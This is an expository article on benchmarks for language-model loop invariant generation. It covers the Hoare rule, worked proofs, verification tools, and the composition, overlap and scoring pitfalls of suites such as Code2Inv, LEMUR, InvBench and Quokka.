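# Benchmarks and metrics for loop invariant generation by language models

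## What a loop invariant must do, and what a test of invariant generation consists of

A loop invariant is a statement about a program's variables that is true every time execution reaches the start of a loop. Program verification, which tries to prove mathematically that software meets its specification, requires invariants for most programs with loops. Researchers have worked on finding them automatically for more than forty years, and since about 2023 they have also asked large language models to write them. Scoring a model requires a collection of programs, a tool that accepts or rejects each answer, and several other choices that can change the score substantially.

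The alternative to proof is testing. Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, the source of most of the field's notation, says programmers usually try a program on particular cases and, once enough of them work, believe that it always will. A proof must also cover the cases nobody tried. Testing every case is infeasible, since two 32-bit inputs already allow about 18 billion billion combinations. Loops add a second difficulty because the number of iterations can depend on the input, and then there is no longest run to check.

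Bounded model checking, as Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) describe it in *ESBMC*, unrolls the loop by copying its body k times, negates the property, and passes the resulting formula to a solver. Any solution is a run that violates the property. This finds shallow bugs quickly and covers all inputs at once, but only for runs of up to k passes, so the proof is incomplete if the loop can run longer.

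### The Hoare rule

An invariant makes the number of passes irrelevant. Write P for what holds before the loop (the precondition), B for the loop condition, S for the loop body, and Q for what should hold afterwards (the postcondition). In test programs Q is usually an assertion placed after the loop, the target assertion. The expression {P} while B do S {Q} then means that if P holds at the start and the loop ends, Q holds at the end. To prove it, one looks for a statement I that meets three conditions, which King and Koutavas (2026), in *Learning from Mutants*, call initiation, preservation and exit:

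- P ⇒ I. The invariant is true when execution first reaches the loop.
- {I ∧ B} S {I}. From any state where I and the loop condition both hold, one pass through the body leads to a state where I holds again.
- I ∧ ¬B ⇒ Q. Once the loop condition is false, I is strong enough to imply the target assertion.

Each of the three conditions concerns at most one pass through the loop. The first ensures that I holds before the first pass, and the second ensures that each pass preserves it, so I still holds whenever the loop stops. A statement that meets the first two conditions is inductive, and one that meets the third is sufficient. Verification tools turn each condition into one or more logical formulas, called verification conditions, and the proof succeeds if all of them are valid.

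The rule does not prove that a loop terminates. Hoare stated that his notation describes a program's results only if the program terminates, so a loop that runs forever satisfies every target assertion. Proving termination takes a separate argument. King and Koutavas, for example, assume termination when they test models on invariants.

### A worked example

Pinto, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Invariants Are Equal*, use this program:

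```
x = 0; y = 100;
while (y > 0) {
    x = x + 3;
    y = y - 5;
}
assert(x > y);
```

Their invariant is 5x + 3y = 300. On entry, x is 0 and y is 100, and 5·0 + 3·100 = 300, so the first condition holds.

For the second, suppose that 5x + 3y = 300 at the start of some pass. The body replaces x by x + 3 and y by y − 5, and the left-hand side becomes

5(x + 3) + 3(y − 5) = 5x + 15 + 3y − 15 = 5x + 3y = 300.

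The gain of 15 cancels the loss of 15. (This step does not even need the loop condition y > 0; many invariants do.)

For the third, the loop has stopped, so y ≤ 0. The invariant gives 5x = 300 − 3y, and −3y is at least 0, so 5x is at least 300 and x is at least 60. Since y ≤ 0, it follows that x > y.

This loop makes exactly 20 passes and ends with x = 60 and y = 0, so a computer could check the result by running it. If y starts at an unknown positive integer n instead of 100, the number of passes is no longer fixed, so running or unrolling the loop a set number of times is not enough. Nearly the same proof works for every n. The invariant becomes 5x + 3y = 3n, the same cancellation preserves it, and at exit 5x ≥ 3n > 0, so x is again positive while y is not.

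(The algebra treats x and y as mathematical integers. Variables in C have a fixed width and can overflow, and a verifier that models C exactly has to account for that.)

It helps to see what goes wrong with other candidates, a candidate being a proposed invariant that no tool has checked yet. When a check fails, the solver can return a concrete state, or a pair of states, that shows the failure. Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LimICE*, sort these counterexamples by the condition that failed, and each kind constrains the next guess differently. For the program above:

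| Candidate | First condition it fails | Counterexample | What the next candidate must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| x > y | entry | x = 0, y = 100 | be true in this state |
| y ≥ 0 | preservation | x = 0, y = 1, then x = 3, y = −4 | be false in the first state or true in both |
| x ≥ 0 | exit | x = 0, y = 0 | be false in this state |

The equation 5x + 3y = 300 meets all three requirements. The candidate y ≥ 0 is true on every actual run, since y goes 100, 95, 90 and so on down to 0. It fails only because the preservation check covers every state that satisfies the candidate, including y = 1, which the program never reaches. So a statement can be true on every execution without being inductive by itself, and papers differ over which of the two properties they count as correctness.

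### Why guessing works when searching does not

Checking the invariant 5x + 3y = 300 took a few lines, but finding invariants is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every program. Shoham (2018), in *Undecidability of Inferring Linear Integer Invariants*, proved this even for the seemingly simple case where the program, the target assertion and the invariant may use only linear arithmetic over integers.

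The proof rests on a small program whose assertion always holds but which has no linear invariant. Given a positive input x, the first loop runs x times, adding x to y1 each time, and the second runs 2x times, adding x to y2 each time. The assertion is y2 = 2·y1. Between the loops y1 equals x², so the reachable states lie on a parabola. A linear formula describes finitely many flat-sided regions, so at least one region must contain infinitely many of these states, along with the points midway between them. For example, a region that contains x = 2, y1 = 4 and x = 4, y1 = 16 also contains x = 3, y1 = 10, which no run produces. From that state the second loop finishes with y2 = 18, while 2·y1 is 20, so the assertion fails. Any linear formula that covers all the reachable states therefore also includes a state that leads to a failure. Shoham then runs an arbitrary two-counter machine (a minimal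 model of a computer) alongside this program so that a linear invariant exists exactly when the machine halts, which no algorithm can decide.

*On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation* (Fijalkow, Lefaucheux and colleagues, 2019) showed that the existence question is decidable for simple linear loops but undecidable for a slightly richer class of programs whose invariants are unions of polyhedra. Since no tool can find an invariant for every program, a success rate applies only to the set of programs on which it was measured.

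Checking an invariant is often mechanical by comparison. Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models* that the three conditions for their introductory example fall within a decidable logic, so an SMT solver (a program that decides whether a logical formula over integers, arrays and the like can be satisfied) can determine whether they hold. But with harder arithmetic or long programs, a tool may run out of time and return no answer.

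This gap between finding and checking is the reason for guess and check, which was in use before language models did the guessing. In 2013, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues built a version that guessed equations from recorded runs, described in *A Data Driven Approach for Algebraic Loop Invariants*. One of their example loops starts with x = y = 0, and each pass adds 1 to y and then adds y to x. From two recorded states, (0, 0) and (1, 1), the algorithm guessed that x, y, x², y² and xy are all equal. The solver refuted this with the state x = 3, y = 2. With more recorded states, the algorithm guessed 2x = y + y², which passed the check. Bhatia, Padhi and colleagues note in *On Scaling Data-Driven Loop Invariant Inference* (2019) that the more variables a program has, the more likely such a learner is to guess wrong or take a long time to find a good guess.

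A language model can take over the guessing. It works from the program text, so it needs no recorded runs, and it was trained on a great deal of code. But it also makes mistakes, and *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows a typical one. In the paper's example program, a counter j runs from 1 to m while a variable a moves up or down by one on each pass, and the target assertion is that a ends between −m and m. ChatGPT-4o proposed that a lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1, and that j is at least 1. Both statements are true, but together with the exit condition j > m they still allow j to be m + 50, which makes the bound on a too loose. The candidate also needed j ≤ m + 1. When Li and colleagues told the model only that its invariants were insufficient, it replaced the bound on a with the target assertion, which is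 not inductive because if a is already m, one more pass can make it m + 1.

A person skimming the first answer might well have accepted it, but the checker did not. Unreliable guesses are usable with a sound checker because a bad candidate wastes time but cannot produce a false proof.

### The verifiers

Four tools come up again and again in published evaluations.

- Z3 is an SMT solver. It takes single formulas rather than whole programs, and other tools use it to settle their verification conditions.
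- Frama-C is an analysis platform for C whose WP plugin turns a program with written-in invariants into verification conditions and passes them to solvers such as Z3.
- ESBMC is a bounded model checker for C and several other languages. It adds k-induction, a form of induction over k consecutive steps that can prove a property for any number of passes.
- UAutomizer, short for Ultimate Automizer, is a model checker for C that repeatedly picks a path to a violation of the assertion and tries to prove that no run can follow it. The Ultimate project lists it as the overall winner of SV-COMP, the annual software verification competition, in every year from 2023 to 2026.

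Only ESBMC and UAutomizer can find invariants unaided. UAutomizer prints the ones it finds along with its proofs. *Model Checking C Programs with Loops via k-Induction and Invariants* (2015) describes how ESBMC was extended to infer simple linear invariants automatically, which strengthen its induction. Frama-C, as Kamath and colleagues configured it, does not construct invariants. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, does not construct them either and relies on the programmer to write one for each loop.

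This difference affects what a success means. If Frama-C proves a program that needs an invariant, whoever supplied the invariant deserves the credit, but UAutomizer might have proved the same program without the model's candidate. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) chose UAutomizer for *Quokka* partly because it can attempt each program alone, which let them measure how much the model's candidate speeds it up.

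### The parts of an evaluation

The first part of a test is the set of programs. Kamath and colleagues gathered 1,166 C programs from earlier collections and kept 469, each with a single loop, a single function, no arrays or pointers, and assertions that hold. Wei and colleagues took 866 programs from SV-COMP, which average 52 lines and include multiple loops, functions, arrays and pointers. Both sets are selections from a much larger pool, and a percentage measured on one selection is a poor guide to results on another. SV-COMP 2026 used 36,402 verification tasks for C alone (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*).

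The next step is the acceptance check. Kamath and colleagues count a program as solved when Frama-C can prove all the conditions using the model's candidates. Wei and colleagues call the verifier twice, once to prove that the candidate is true at its place in the program and once to prove the target assertion assuming the candidate. The same answer could pass one check and fail the other.

The number of attempts and the time allowed matter as much. Kamath and colleagues sampled up to 15 answers per program. Wei and colleagues reported results for single answers and for best-of-N, where the tool checks N candidates and keeps the one that works best. King and Koutavas let the model use error messages to repair its answer, up to a fixed number of tries. Every evaluation also sets a time limit, so a good candidate can still fail because the solver runs out of time.

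The baseline is the verifier's result without a language model. With GPT-5.2, the strongest of the nine models Wei and colleagues ran, their system solved 710 of the 866 tasks within 500 seconds each. UAutomizer alone solved all but one of those 710 in the same time. With a limit of 60 seconds, the system with the model solved 21 more tasks than UAutomizer alone.

Finally, a test should be independent of the model's training data. SV-COMP's programs are public, so a model may have seen them in training, a problem known as contamination. Wei and colleagues respond that the public collection contains no invariants, so having seen a program does not directly reveal the answer. This is reasonable, but it doesn't cover invariants published elsewhere, in papers or in the output of other tools. Older scores are also getting harder to re-examine. King and Koutavas report that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4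 from its API in 2026, so nobody can now rerun the early GPT-4 experiments or test that model on programs written after its training ended.

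## Code2Inv and the small linear-arithmetic collections

Code2Inv is a collection of 133 short C programs for testing tools that find loop invariants. Si, Dai and colleagues put it together in 2018 for *Learning Loop Invariants for Program Verification*, where they used it to test a neural network also named Code2Inv. The programs are easy by current standards, but they still matter because papers on language models keep reporting scores on them and later researchers copied them into larger suites.

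### The programs

Each program sets or constrains a few integer variables, runs one loop, and ends with one assertion. The loop body can contain nested if-statements but no second loop. The arithmetic is linear, so programs add and subtract variables and multiply them only by constants. Some conditions call an unknown function that represents outside input, so a proof has to cover both outcomes of the condition.

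Si and colleagues drew 160 programs from three sources: 46 from a 2013 paper by Dillig and others, 40 that Garg and others added in 2016, and 74 from the 2017 SyGuS competition, a contest for tools that construct formulas or code from a specification. The competition set overlapped with the other two, and removing the duplicates left 133 programs.

The public repository, PL-ML's *Code2Inv*, pairs each C file with an SMT solver input file containing the program's verification conditions, so Z3 can check a candidate invariant without parsing any C. This convenience probably explains some of the collection's popularity.

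Here is one of the programs, slightly condensed. An asterisk means that either outcome is possible.

```
x = 0; y = 0;
while (*) {
    if (*) { x++; y = 100; }
    else if (*) {
        if (x >= 4) { x++; y++; }
        if (x < 0) y--;
    }
}
assert(x < 4 || y > 2);
```

Si and colleagues give the invariant x ≥ 0 ∧ (x < 4 ∨ y ≥ 100). The variable x starts at 0 and never decreases. It can reach 4 only through the first branch, which sets y to 100, and from then on y never drops below 100.

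They add that a solver would reject the second part on its own, because y-- could push y below 100. This looks like a mistake, because y-- runs only when x is negative, and then x < 4 is true whatever happens to y. The assertion is already inductive. The first branch sets y to 100, the second increases y if x is at least 4, and y-- leaves x < 4 true. A model could therefore solve this program by copying the assertion into its answer.

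There is a general version of this trick. The exit condition I ∧ ¬B ⇒ Q is equivalent to I ⇒ (B ∨ Q). The formula "the loop condition holds or the assertion holds" is therefore always sufficient, and it is the weakest candidate that is. Anyone can write it down without reading the loop body, although it may turn out not to be inductive. It works on the example that opens the same paper, where y can start at any integer:

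```
x = -50;
while (x < 0) { x = x + y; y = y + 1; }
assert(y > 0);
```

The formula is x < 0 ∨ y > 0. It holds on entry because x is −50. It also holds after each pass, because if y ≤ 0 at the end of a pass, then y was negative before it, and adding y to a negative x left x negative. LoopInvGen, a search-based tool that won the invariant track of the SyGuS competition in 2017, crashed on this program after 1,119 calls to Z3, while the Code2Inv network found the formula after 26 calls.

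Proofs for other loops need a fact that appears nowhere in the program text. *CLN2INV* (Ryan, Wong and colleagues, 2019) uses a loop that starts with t = 10 and u = 0, subtracts 1 from t and adds 2 to u on each pass, and stops when t is 0. The assertion is u = 20. The condition "t ≠ 0 or u = 20" is not inductive, because t = 1 and u = 0 satisfy it, but the next pass gives t = 0 and u = 2, which violate it. The proof needs the equation 2t + u = 20.

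### Scores from 2018 to 2025

The Code2Inv network builds a formula piece by piece and learns by trial and error from Z3's responses. In the main experiment it started from scratch on every program. It solved 106 of the 133 programs with a limit of 12 hours per program, and 92 with a limit of one hour.

CLN2INV runs the loop on random inputs and records the runs. It then picks a formula template with unknown constants and trains a small network, structured like the template, until the constants fit the recordings. After Ryan and colleagues removed nine programs they considered invalid, CLN2INV solved all of the remaining 124, taking 1.1 seconds each on average.

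Researchers began testing language models on the collection in 2023. Wu, Barrett and Narodytska (2023), in *Lemur*, combined OpenAI's GPT models with the bounded model checker ESBMC. Their system, LEMUR, first runs ESBMC alone on each program and queries the model only if ESBMC fails. With GPT-4 it solved 107 programs. Bharti, Kumar and colleagues (August 2025), in *Loop Invariant Generation*, tested OpenAI's reasoning models o1, o1-mini and o3-mini. For each program, the model received the C code, its control-flow graph and the SMT file, and could propose up to five invariants. After each failure, it received a counterexample or error message from Z3. All three models solved all 133 programs.

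| System | Year | Limit per program | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code2Inv | 2018 | 12 hours | 106 of 133 |
| Code2Inv | 2018 | 1 hour | 92 of 133 |
| LoopInvGen | 2018 | 12 hours | 77 of 133 |
| Code2Inv, rerun | 2019 | 1 hour | 90 of 124 |
| LoopInvGen, rerun | 2019 | 1 hour | 104 of 124 |
| CLN2INV | 2019 | 1 hour | 124 of 124 |
| ESBMC alone | 2023 | 10 minutes | 68 of 133 |
| LEMUR with GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 10 minutes | 103 of 133 |
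| LEMUR with GPT-4 | 2023 | 10 minutes | 107 of 133 |
| o1, o1-mini and o3-mini, each with Z3 | 2025 | 5 proposals | 133 of 133 |

Some of these numbers are not directly comparable because the time limits differ. The LEMUR paper calls it surprising that a general-purpose model beat a network built for invariants, by 107 programs to 92, but 92 is the network's result with one hour. With 12 hours it solved 106. LEMUR had only ten minutes, so it still comes out ahead on speed. Bharti and colleagues also quote only the 92.

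LoopInvGen's score rose from 77 to 104 between 2018 and 2019, even though it had a twelfth of the time. A newer release may explain the increase, since Si and colleagues describe LoopInvGen as the 2017 competition winner and Ryan and colleagues describe it as the 2018 winner. It trails the Code2Inv network by 29 programs in the earlier paper but leads it by 14 in the later one. A baseline score copied from an older paper can therefore be out of date by more than the gap between the tools being compared.

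LEMUR runs ESBMC first, and ESBMC solves 68 programs on its own, so GPT-4 accounts for roughly 39 of LEMUR's 107. Bharti and colleagues use Z3 only to check candidates, so all 133 of their solved programs rely on invariants from a language model.

### How hard the collection is

Ryan and colleagues also ran CLN2INV with learning switched off. This version tries fixed formulas built from constants, conditions and variables that a simple analysis extracts from the code. It solved 91 of the 124 programs, one more than the Code2Inv network solved in an hour.

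Basic heuristics solve 91 of the valid programs, nearly three quarters, as the authors themselves say. The two examples from Si and colleagues, where the formula is the assertion or the assertion joined to the loop condition, show how simple some of the solutions are. On this collection, 91 is therefore a more sensible baseline than 0. A tool that scores 104 has solved only 13 more programs than the heuristics, which left 33 unsolved.

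The CLN2INV paper also introduces 12 harder problems, whose invariants combine several multi-variable constraints with "and" and "or" and are hard to guess from the program text. CLN2INV solved each in under 20 seconds, while LoopInvGen and Code2Inv timed out after an hour on all 12. The problems were designed to show what CLN2INV can do, so the gap probably overstates its advantage. Still, they confirm that the original collection contains few problems of this kind.

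### The nine invalid programs

Ryan and colleagues removed nine programs because, they report, each has an input that satisfies the precondition but leads to a violation of the postcondition after the loop. If they are right, the Hoare rule implies that no acceptable invariant exists for these programs.

Suppose a candidate I passes all three checks on such a program, and run the program on the bad input. The entry and preservation conditions guarantee that I still holds when the loop stops, and the exit condition then makes the assertion true there. But this input violates the assertion, so no such I exists. A toy example (not one of the nine) makes it concrete:

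```
x = n;
while (x > 0) x = x - 1;
assert(x == 0);
```

If n is −3, the loop never runs and the assertion fails. Any invariant would have to include x = −3 to pass the entry check and exclude it to pass the exit check. Adding the assumption n ≥ 0 makes the program valid, and the invariant x ≥ 0 proves it.

The 133 of 133 result reported by Bharti and colleagues is puzzling. It includes the 124 programs that CLN2INV solved and nine more that should be impossible to solve, even with a stronger model, if the programs are as Ryan and colleagues describe them. Bharti and colleagues do not mention invalid programs.

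The same puzzle appears in other papers. In 2024, Wu, Cao and colleagues built a suite of 316 programs, including all 133 from Code2Inv, for *LLM Meets Bounded Model Checking*. If nine of the 316 cannot be proved, the maximum score is 307, yet their tool LaM4Inv solved 309 and Clause2Inv (2025) solved 312. At least two of the nine would then have passed LaM4Inv's check, and at least five would have passed Clause2Inv's.

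One explanation is that somebody repaired the programs after 2019, for example by adding a missing assumption as in the toy program. The SMT files might also differ from the C files. If an SMT file includes a constraint that the C code lacks, a formula can work as an invariant for the SMT file but not for the C code. Or the check might accept wrong answers.

That last possibility is worth checking because the solver input that Bharti and colleagues show in their 2025 paper has three assertions, each the negation of one Hoare condition, followed by a single satisfiability check. An SMT solver treats separate assertions as joined by "and", so it would look for one assignment that violates all three conditions at once. No such assignment exists, because violating the entry condition requires I to be false in the state and violating preservation requires it to be true. Taken literally, the check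 would accept every candidate that parses. In LaM4Inv, Wu and colleagues join the three negations with "or", so a single violation is enough to reject a candidate. Three separate checks would also work.

The paper's example suggests that the implementation does not follow the literal reading. For 122.c, the model first proposed sn = i − 1, and Z3 rejected it with the counterexample i = 0, size = −2, sn = −1. This state violates only the exit condition, so the solver must have tested that condition separately or joined the negations with "or". Elsewhere, the paper also describes a result for each of the three checks.

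The accepted repair is i ≥ 1 ∧ sn = i − 1 ∧ i ≤ size + 1. The first and last conjuncts imply size ≥ 0, so the formula holds on entry only if the program rules out a negative size. The paper does not show the precondition. If 122.c has no such assumption, Z3 should have rejected the repair at the entry check.

None of this establishes a cause. LaM4Inv's result of 309 makes a bug in a single group's checker a less likely explanation, because LaM4Inv's published check is sound. But several groups could have started from the same altered files. Running a bounded model checker on the 133 C files and comparing any violations with the SMT versions would probably settle the question. Until someone publishes that comparison, the 2025 result supports the claim that reasoning models solve essentially all of the valid programs, but the last nine remain unexplained.

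### The 316-program suite

Wu and colleagues expanded the collection because 133 programs were too narrow a test. They added 84 problems from the 2019 SyGuS competition and 99 from the 2024 SV-COMP collection, for a total of 316. Each problem still consists of a short C program with one loop, possibly with nested if-statements, and matching SMT files.

One program from the suite shows how LaM4Inv uses a language model. The program assumes mid > 0, lo = 0 and hi = 2·mid. While mid > 0, its loop adds 1 to lo and subtracts 1 from both hi and mid. The assertion is lo = hi. A valid invariant is hi − lo = 2·mid ∧ mid ≥ 0. When the loop exits, mid must be 0, so hi and lo are equal.

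The GPT model did not produce this invariant in any of four answers. One answer contained the equation without mid ≥ 0, and another contained mid ≥ 0 with a wrong equation. LaM4Inv splits such answers into parts, uses bounded model checking to discard parts that fail on some short run, and joins the remaining parts into a new candidate for the solver. A tool that judged whole answers would discard the equation, because the equation alone fails the exit check (with mid = −1, lo = 0 and hi = −2). Clause2Inv asks the model for individual clauses from the start.

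LaM4Inv solved 309 programs, while the best of eight earlier tools, including CLN2INV, solved 219. CLN2INV had a perfect score on Code2Inv, but if it solved the same 124 programs again, it solved at most 95 of the 183 new ones, or about half. Its templates evidently suited the older collection much better than similar programs from elsewhere.

### The 460-program suite

By 2026 tools had little room to improve on the 316-program suite. Li and colleagues gave this as a reason for building a larger suite for their tool LORIS, which they published in May 2026. They started with 313 of the programs and left out three that use floating-point numbers, which their version of Frama-C did not support.

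They then added programs from the Microsoft collection of Kamath and colleagues, which contains Code2Inv and several other older sets, and from every SV-COMP directory whose name begins with "loop". From these they kept programs with a single loop and a single function, and they removed duplicates. The final suite has 460 programs. Some of the added programs involve nonlinear properties, unlike the 313 core programs.

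Removing duplicates was essential here because Code2Inv programs were added through two routes and SV-COMP programs through at least two. Some duplicates are easy to miss, since a program with renamed variables or a rewritten condition can pose the same problem without matching the original text.

With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of the 460 programs, LaM4Inv 414 and Clause2Inv 409, where a program counts as solved if any of five runs succeeds. Of the two older tools, Clause2Inv led LaM4Inv by three programs on the smaller suite but trails it by five on the larger one.

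The overlap allows a rough estimate for the new programs alone. If all 313 core programs survived the removal of duplicates, there are 147 additions. Even a tool that solved the whole core must have found the rest of its score among them, which sets a minimum:

| Tool, with GPT-4.1 | Solved of 460 | Minimum solved of the 147 additions |
|---|---|---|
| LORIS | 445 (97%) | 132 (90%) |
| LaM4Inv | 414 (90%) | 101 (69%) |
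| Clause2Inv | 409 (89%) | 96 (65%) |

LaM4Inv had solved at least 306 of the 313 core programs in 2024. If it did as well in the rerun, it solved at most 108 of the added programs, or 73%. The same reasoning gives at most 100, or 68%, for Clause2Inv. These figures are approximate because the reruns used a different checker and probably a different model. Still, LaM4Inv seems to have solved about 70% of the programs that were new to the comparison, after scoring 98% on its own suite and 90% on the next one.

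### Why the scores are not independent

Code2Inv makes up 42% of the 316-program suite and up to 29% of the 460-program one. Results on Code2Inv therefore determine a good part of the score on both suites, so high scores on all three are only partly independent evidence.

Anything peculiar about those programs also affects all three scores. The scores all rise if a tool's prompt or templates happen to fit the programs, or if a model memorised them in training. Invalid programs also carry over between suites unless somebody notices and repairs them. The overlap extends beyond these suites, since *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification* (Kamath, 2024) lists Code2Inv among the sources for its safety tests, together with SV-COMP and other collections.

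Shared programs are useful when two tools run on exactly the same set, since neither gets easier problems. But to show that a method generalises beyond Code2Inv, a paper that uses a merged suite would need to report results separately for each source collection.

### What is left to solve

The linear suites are close to saturated. Clause2Inv solves 312 of the 316 programs in the smaller suite, so a new tool can beat it there by at most four. On the larger suite, LORIS with GPT-4.1 leaves 15 programs unsolved. Li and colleagues attribute a few of their failures to Frama-C's handling of certain C features or to benchmark code that cannot be verified. They do not connect the unverifiable code to the nine programs from 2019, but some of those may well still be in the set.

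The suites also no longer distinguish well between models. LORIS solved between 431 and 445 programs with five models, ranging from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results differ by 14 programs, or three percentage points, although the models vary considerably in size and price. All five date from 2024 or 2025, so a current model has even less room to show an improvement.

A few of the remaining programs are genuinely difficult. One that LORIS failed to solve with GPT-4.1 has the same assertion as the first example above, x < 4 ∨ y > 2, and a similar loop. This time copying the assertion does not work, because one branch adds 1 to x and 100 to y. That branch takes x = 3 and y = −100, which satisfy the assertion, to x = 4 and y = 0, which violate it. The invariant has to exclude negative values of y, but another branch replaces y with −y, which appears to produce them.

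That replacement never happens. It requires y > 10w and z ≥ 100x, but on every run z equals 10w and y is at most 100x. Together, these conditions would imply y > 10w = z ≥ 100x ≥ y, which is impossible. GPT-4.1 assumed that y could become negative, and after feedback it kept trying to repair the negative case.

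## Test sets drawn from the software verification competition

The 316-program and 460-program suites both contain programs from SV-COMP, and several other test sets come mostly or entirely from it. The competition has compared automatic verifiers every year since 2012. Its programs are in a public repository that anyone can add to, and they range from tiny loops to Linux device drivers. Much of the repository is not useful for testing invariant generation, so each research group has picked its own subset. The choice of subset can determine whether a tool with a language model beats a conventional verifier.

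### Tasks and expected verdicts

A verification task consists of a program, a property and an expected result, which is True if the program satisfies the property and False otherwise. SV-COMP uses six properties for C. The most relevant one here is that no run reaches a function called `reach_error`. Programs express assertions through a small helper that checks a condition and calls `reach_error` if the condition is false. The assertion can appear anywhere, including inside a loop, whereas Code2Inv always puts it after the loop. The other five properties concern memory safety, memory cleanup, integer overflow, data races and termination.

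The competition gives many people a reason to check the expected results. As Beyer and Strejček describe, the organisers run all the verifiers during a training phase and share the results, and teams can then report tasks that look wrong. Each verifier has 15 minutes of CPU time and 15 GB of memory per task. It earns 2 points for a correct True and 1 for a correct False, and it loses 32 for a wrong True and 16 for a wrong False. One wrong proof cancels 16 correct ones, so teams have a strong incentive to dispute any expected verdict they think is wrong. Under these rules, someone would probably have soon noticed the nine doubtful Code2Inv programs.

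### Why the collection needs filtering

The 2026 edition has 36,402 C tasks (up from 33,353 a year earlier) but fewer programs than tasks, because one program can appear under several properties. SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks*, the page that defines the categories, lists the same 14 directories of loop programs under assertions, overflow, memory safety and termination. Only the assertion version poses the problem from the Hoare rule. To prove termination, for example, a tool needs an expression that decreases on every pass through the loop and cannot drop below zero.

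ReachSafety, the main group of assertion tasks, contains 14,375 of the 36,402 tasks. Many of these are unsuitable too. Some have an expected result of False, so no invariant for them can be both inductive and sufficient. The competition's maximum scores imply that about 38% of ReachSafety tasks are of this kind, if each category counts equally. Others have no loops. Four directories in the Recursive category, such as `recursified_loop-crafted`, appear to contain loop programs rewritten with recursive functions.

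After removing all of these, a group still has to decide how hard the remaining programs should be. Groups usually measure difficulty by whether UAutomizer solves a program and, if so, how long it takes.

### One loop and one function: Loopy

Kamath and colleagues wanted to test reasoning about integers and little else. Their tool is called Loopy, and other papers use that name for the test set as well. The 1,166 programs that they started with came partly from SV-COMP, from every directory whose name begins with "loop". They then dropped programs with arrays or pointers, programs longer than 500 lines, and programs whose meaning was unclear, such as those that use the result of an `assert` call as an if-condition without defining what it returns. That left 1,005:

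| | One function | Several functions |
|---|---|---|
| No loop | 58 | 122 |
| One loop | 555 | 30 |
| Several loops | 214 | 26 |

The programs include 180 with no loop. Kamath and colleagues kept the 555 with one loop and one function. An assertion can fail in 86 of these, and the other 469 make up the test set. The verdicts on whether assertions can fail came from the original collections, UAutomizer and manual inspection.

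Choosing directories by name leaves out `nla-digbench` and `nla-digbench-scaling`, two directories of programs with nonlinear arithmetic that are in the Loops category in the 2026 listing. It also picks up `loop-floats-scientific-comp`, which belongs to the Floats category. This may be why Kamath and colleagues report three failures on programs that need floating-point reasoning, in a set meant for integers.

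They also removed comments, which could have given the model hints, and rewrote the assertions in Frama-C's notation. Anyone who wants to run another verifier on the set has to convert the assertions back.

Some papers give the size of Loopy's set as 469 programs and others as 638. The larger figure includes 169 programs with arrays or pointers that Kamath's 2024 paper added. The added programs have one function each but average 4.4 loops, and one has 13. The paper also uses 31 recursive programs without loops and 281 termination problems, but neither group requires a loop invariant that proves an assertion.

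### Programs that defeat the verifiers: LEMUR

For the second experiment with LEMUR, Wu and colleagues chose 47 SV-COMP programs that neither UAutomizer nor ESBMC could solve in ten minutes. In each program the assertion should hold, and none has more than 150 tokens of code. (A count of 180 for LEMUR's test set includes the 133 Code2Inv programs from its first experiment.)

Verifiers can fail on even very short programs. In one example from the paper, a loop keeps adding 4 to an unsigned 32-bit integer x that starts at 0, and the assertion is that x never equals 30. In the 2023 competition, 19 of 24 tools, including UAutomizer, failed on a similar program. The invariant is that x is divisible by 4, which holds even after overflow because 2³² is also divisible by 4.

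GPT-4 consistently proposed this invariant. Wu and colleagues explain that verifiers like UAutomizer usually build their candidates from operators and values already in the program, and this program has no modulo operator. So at least some of the 47 programs are hard for a reason that does not affect a language model.

With 15 minutes per program, LEMUR solved 25 with GPT-4 and 14 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. UAutomizer solved one in 824 seconds and ESBMC solved one in 676, both longer than the ten-minute limit used to filter the programs. If the filter and the test had used the same limit, the verifiers would presumably have solved none.

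### Programs that UAutomizer solves: InvBench and Quokka

Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *InvBench*, instead selected only problems that UAutomizer could solve. They collected 899 SV-COMP problems that need loop invariants and ran UAutomizer on each for up to 600 seconds. They put problems solved within 30 seconds in an easy group and those that took between 30 and 600 seconds in a hard group, then drew 113 at random from each, for a total of 226.

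The rule suits the paper's purpose because testing whether a model's invariant makes UAutomizer faster requires a baseline time. Random sampling also rules out hand-picking. But the equal split is a design choice, so an average over all 226 would not estimate performance on the original pool.

Its successor Quokka, which Wei and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, has 866 tasks and also concentrates on problems that UAutomizer can solve in the time allowed. When GPT-5.2's prompt included two examples, Quokka solved 730 tasks within 60 seconds. UAutomizer alone solved all but 20 of these in the same time, so it can solve at least 710 of the 866 tasks (82%) within a minute. The mix of easy and hard tasks is probably different from InvBench's, where half the programs take UAutomizer more than 30 seconds. Percentages on the two sets are not comparable, even though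 both sets come from SV-COMP and use the same baseline verifier.

### One instance per loop: WONDA

Pinto and colleagues used 219 of the InvBench programs in March 2026 to test WONDA, a method for preparing training data. They made each loop a separate test instance, which gave 362 instances. They also tell the model which loop to use, whereas InvBench lets it choose where to put its invariant.

One of their examples shows what this does to the test. Here it is, slightly condensed, with x between 0 and 50 and y between 1 and 50:

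```
r = x;
while (r >= y) {
    a = 1; b = y;
    while (r >= 2*b) {
        assert(r >= 2*y*a);
        a *= 2; b *= 2;
    }
    r -= b;
}
```

The useful invariant at the inner loop is a·y = b. It holds when that loop starts, since a = 1 and b = y, and doubling both a and b preserves it. Inside the loop r is at least 2b, which equals 2·y·a, so the assertion follows. UAutomizer takes 214 seconds to verify this program without the invariant and about 5 seconds with it.

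The outer loop also counts as an instance, with the same 214-second baseline. But each pass of the outer loop resets a and b before the inner loop starts, so a relation between them at the outer loop does not help prove the assertion. A model may fail on this instance because there was no useful invariant to find. Programs with many loops also carry more weight, because each program contributes several instances with the same baseline time.

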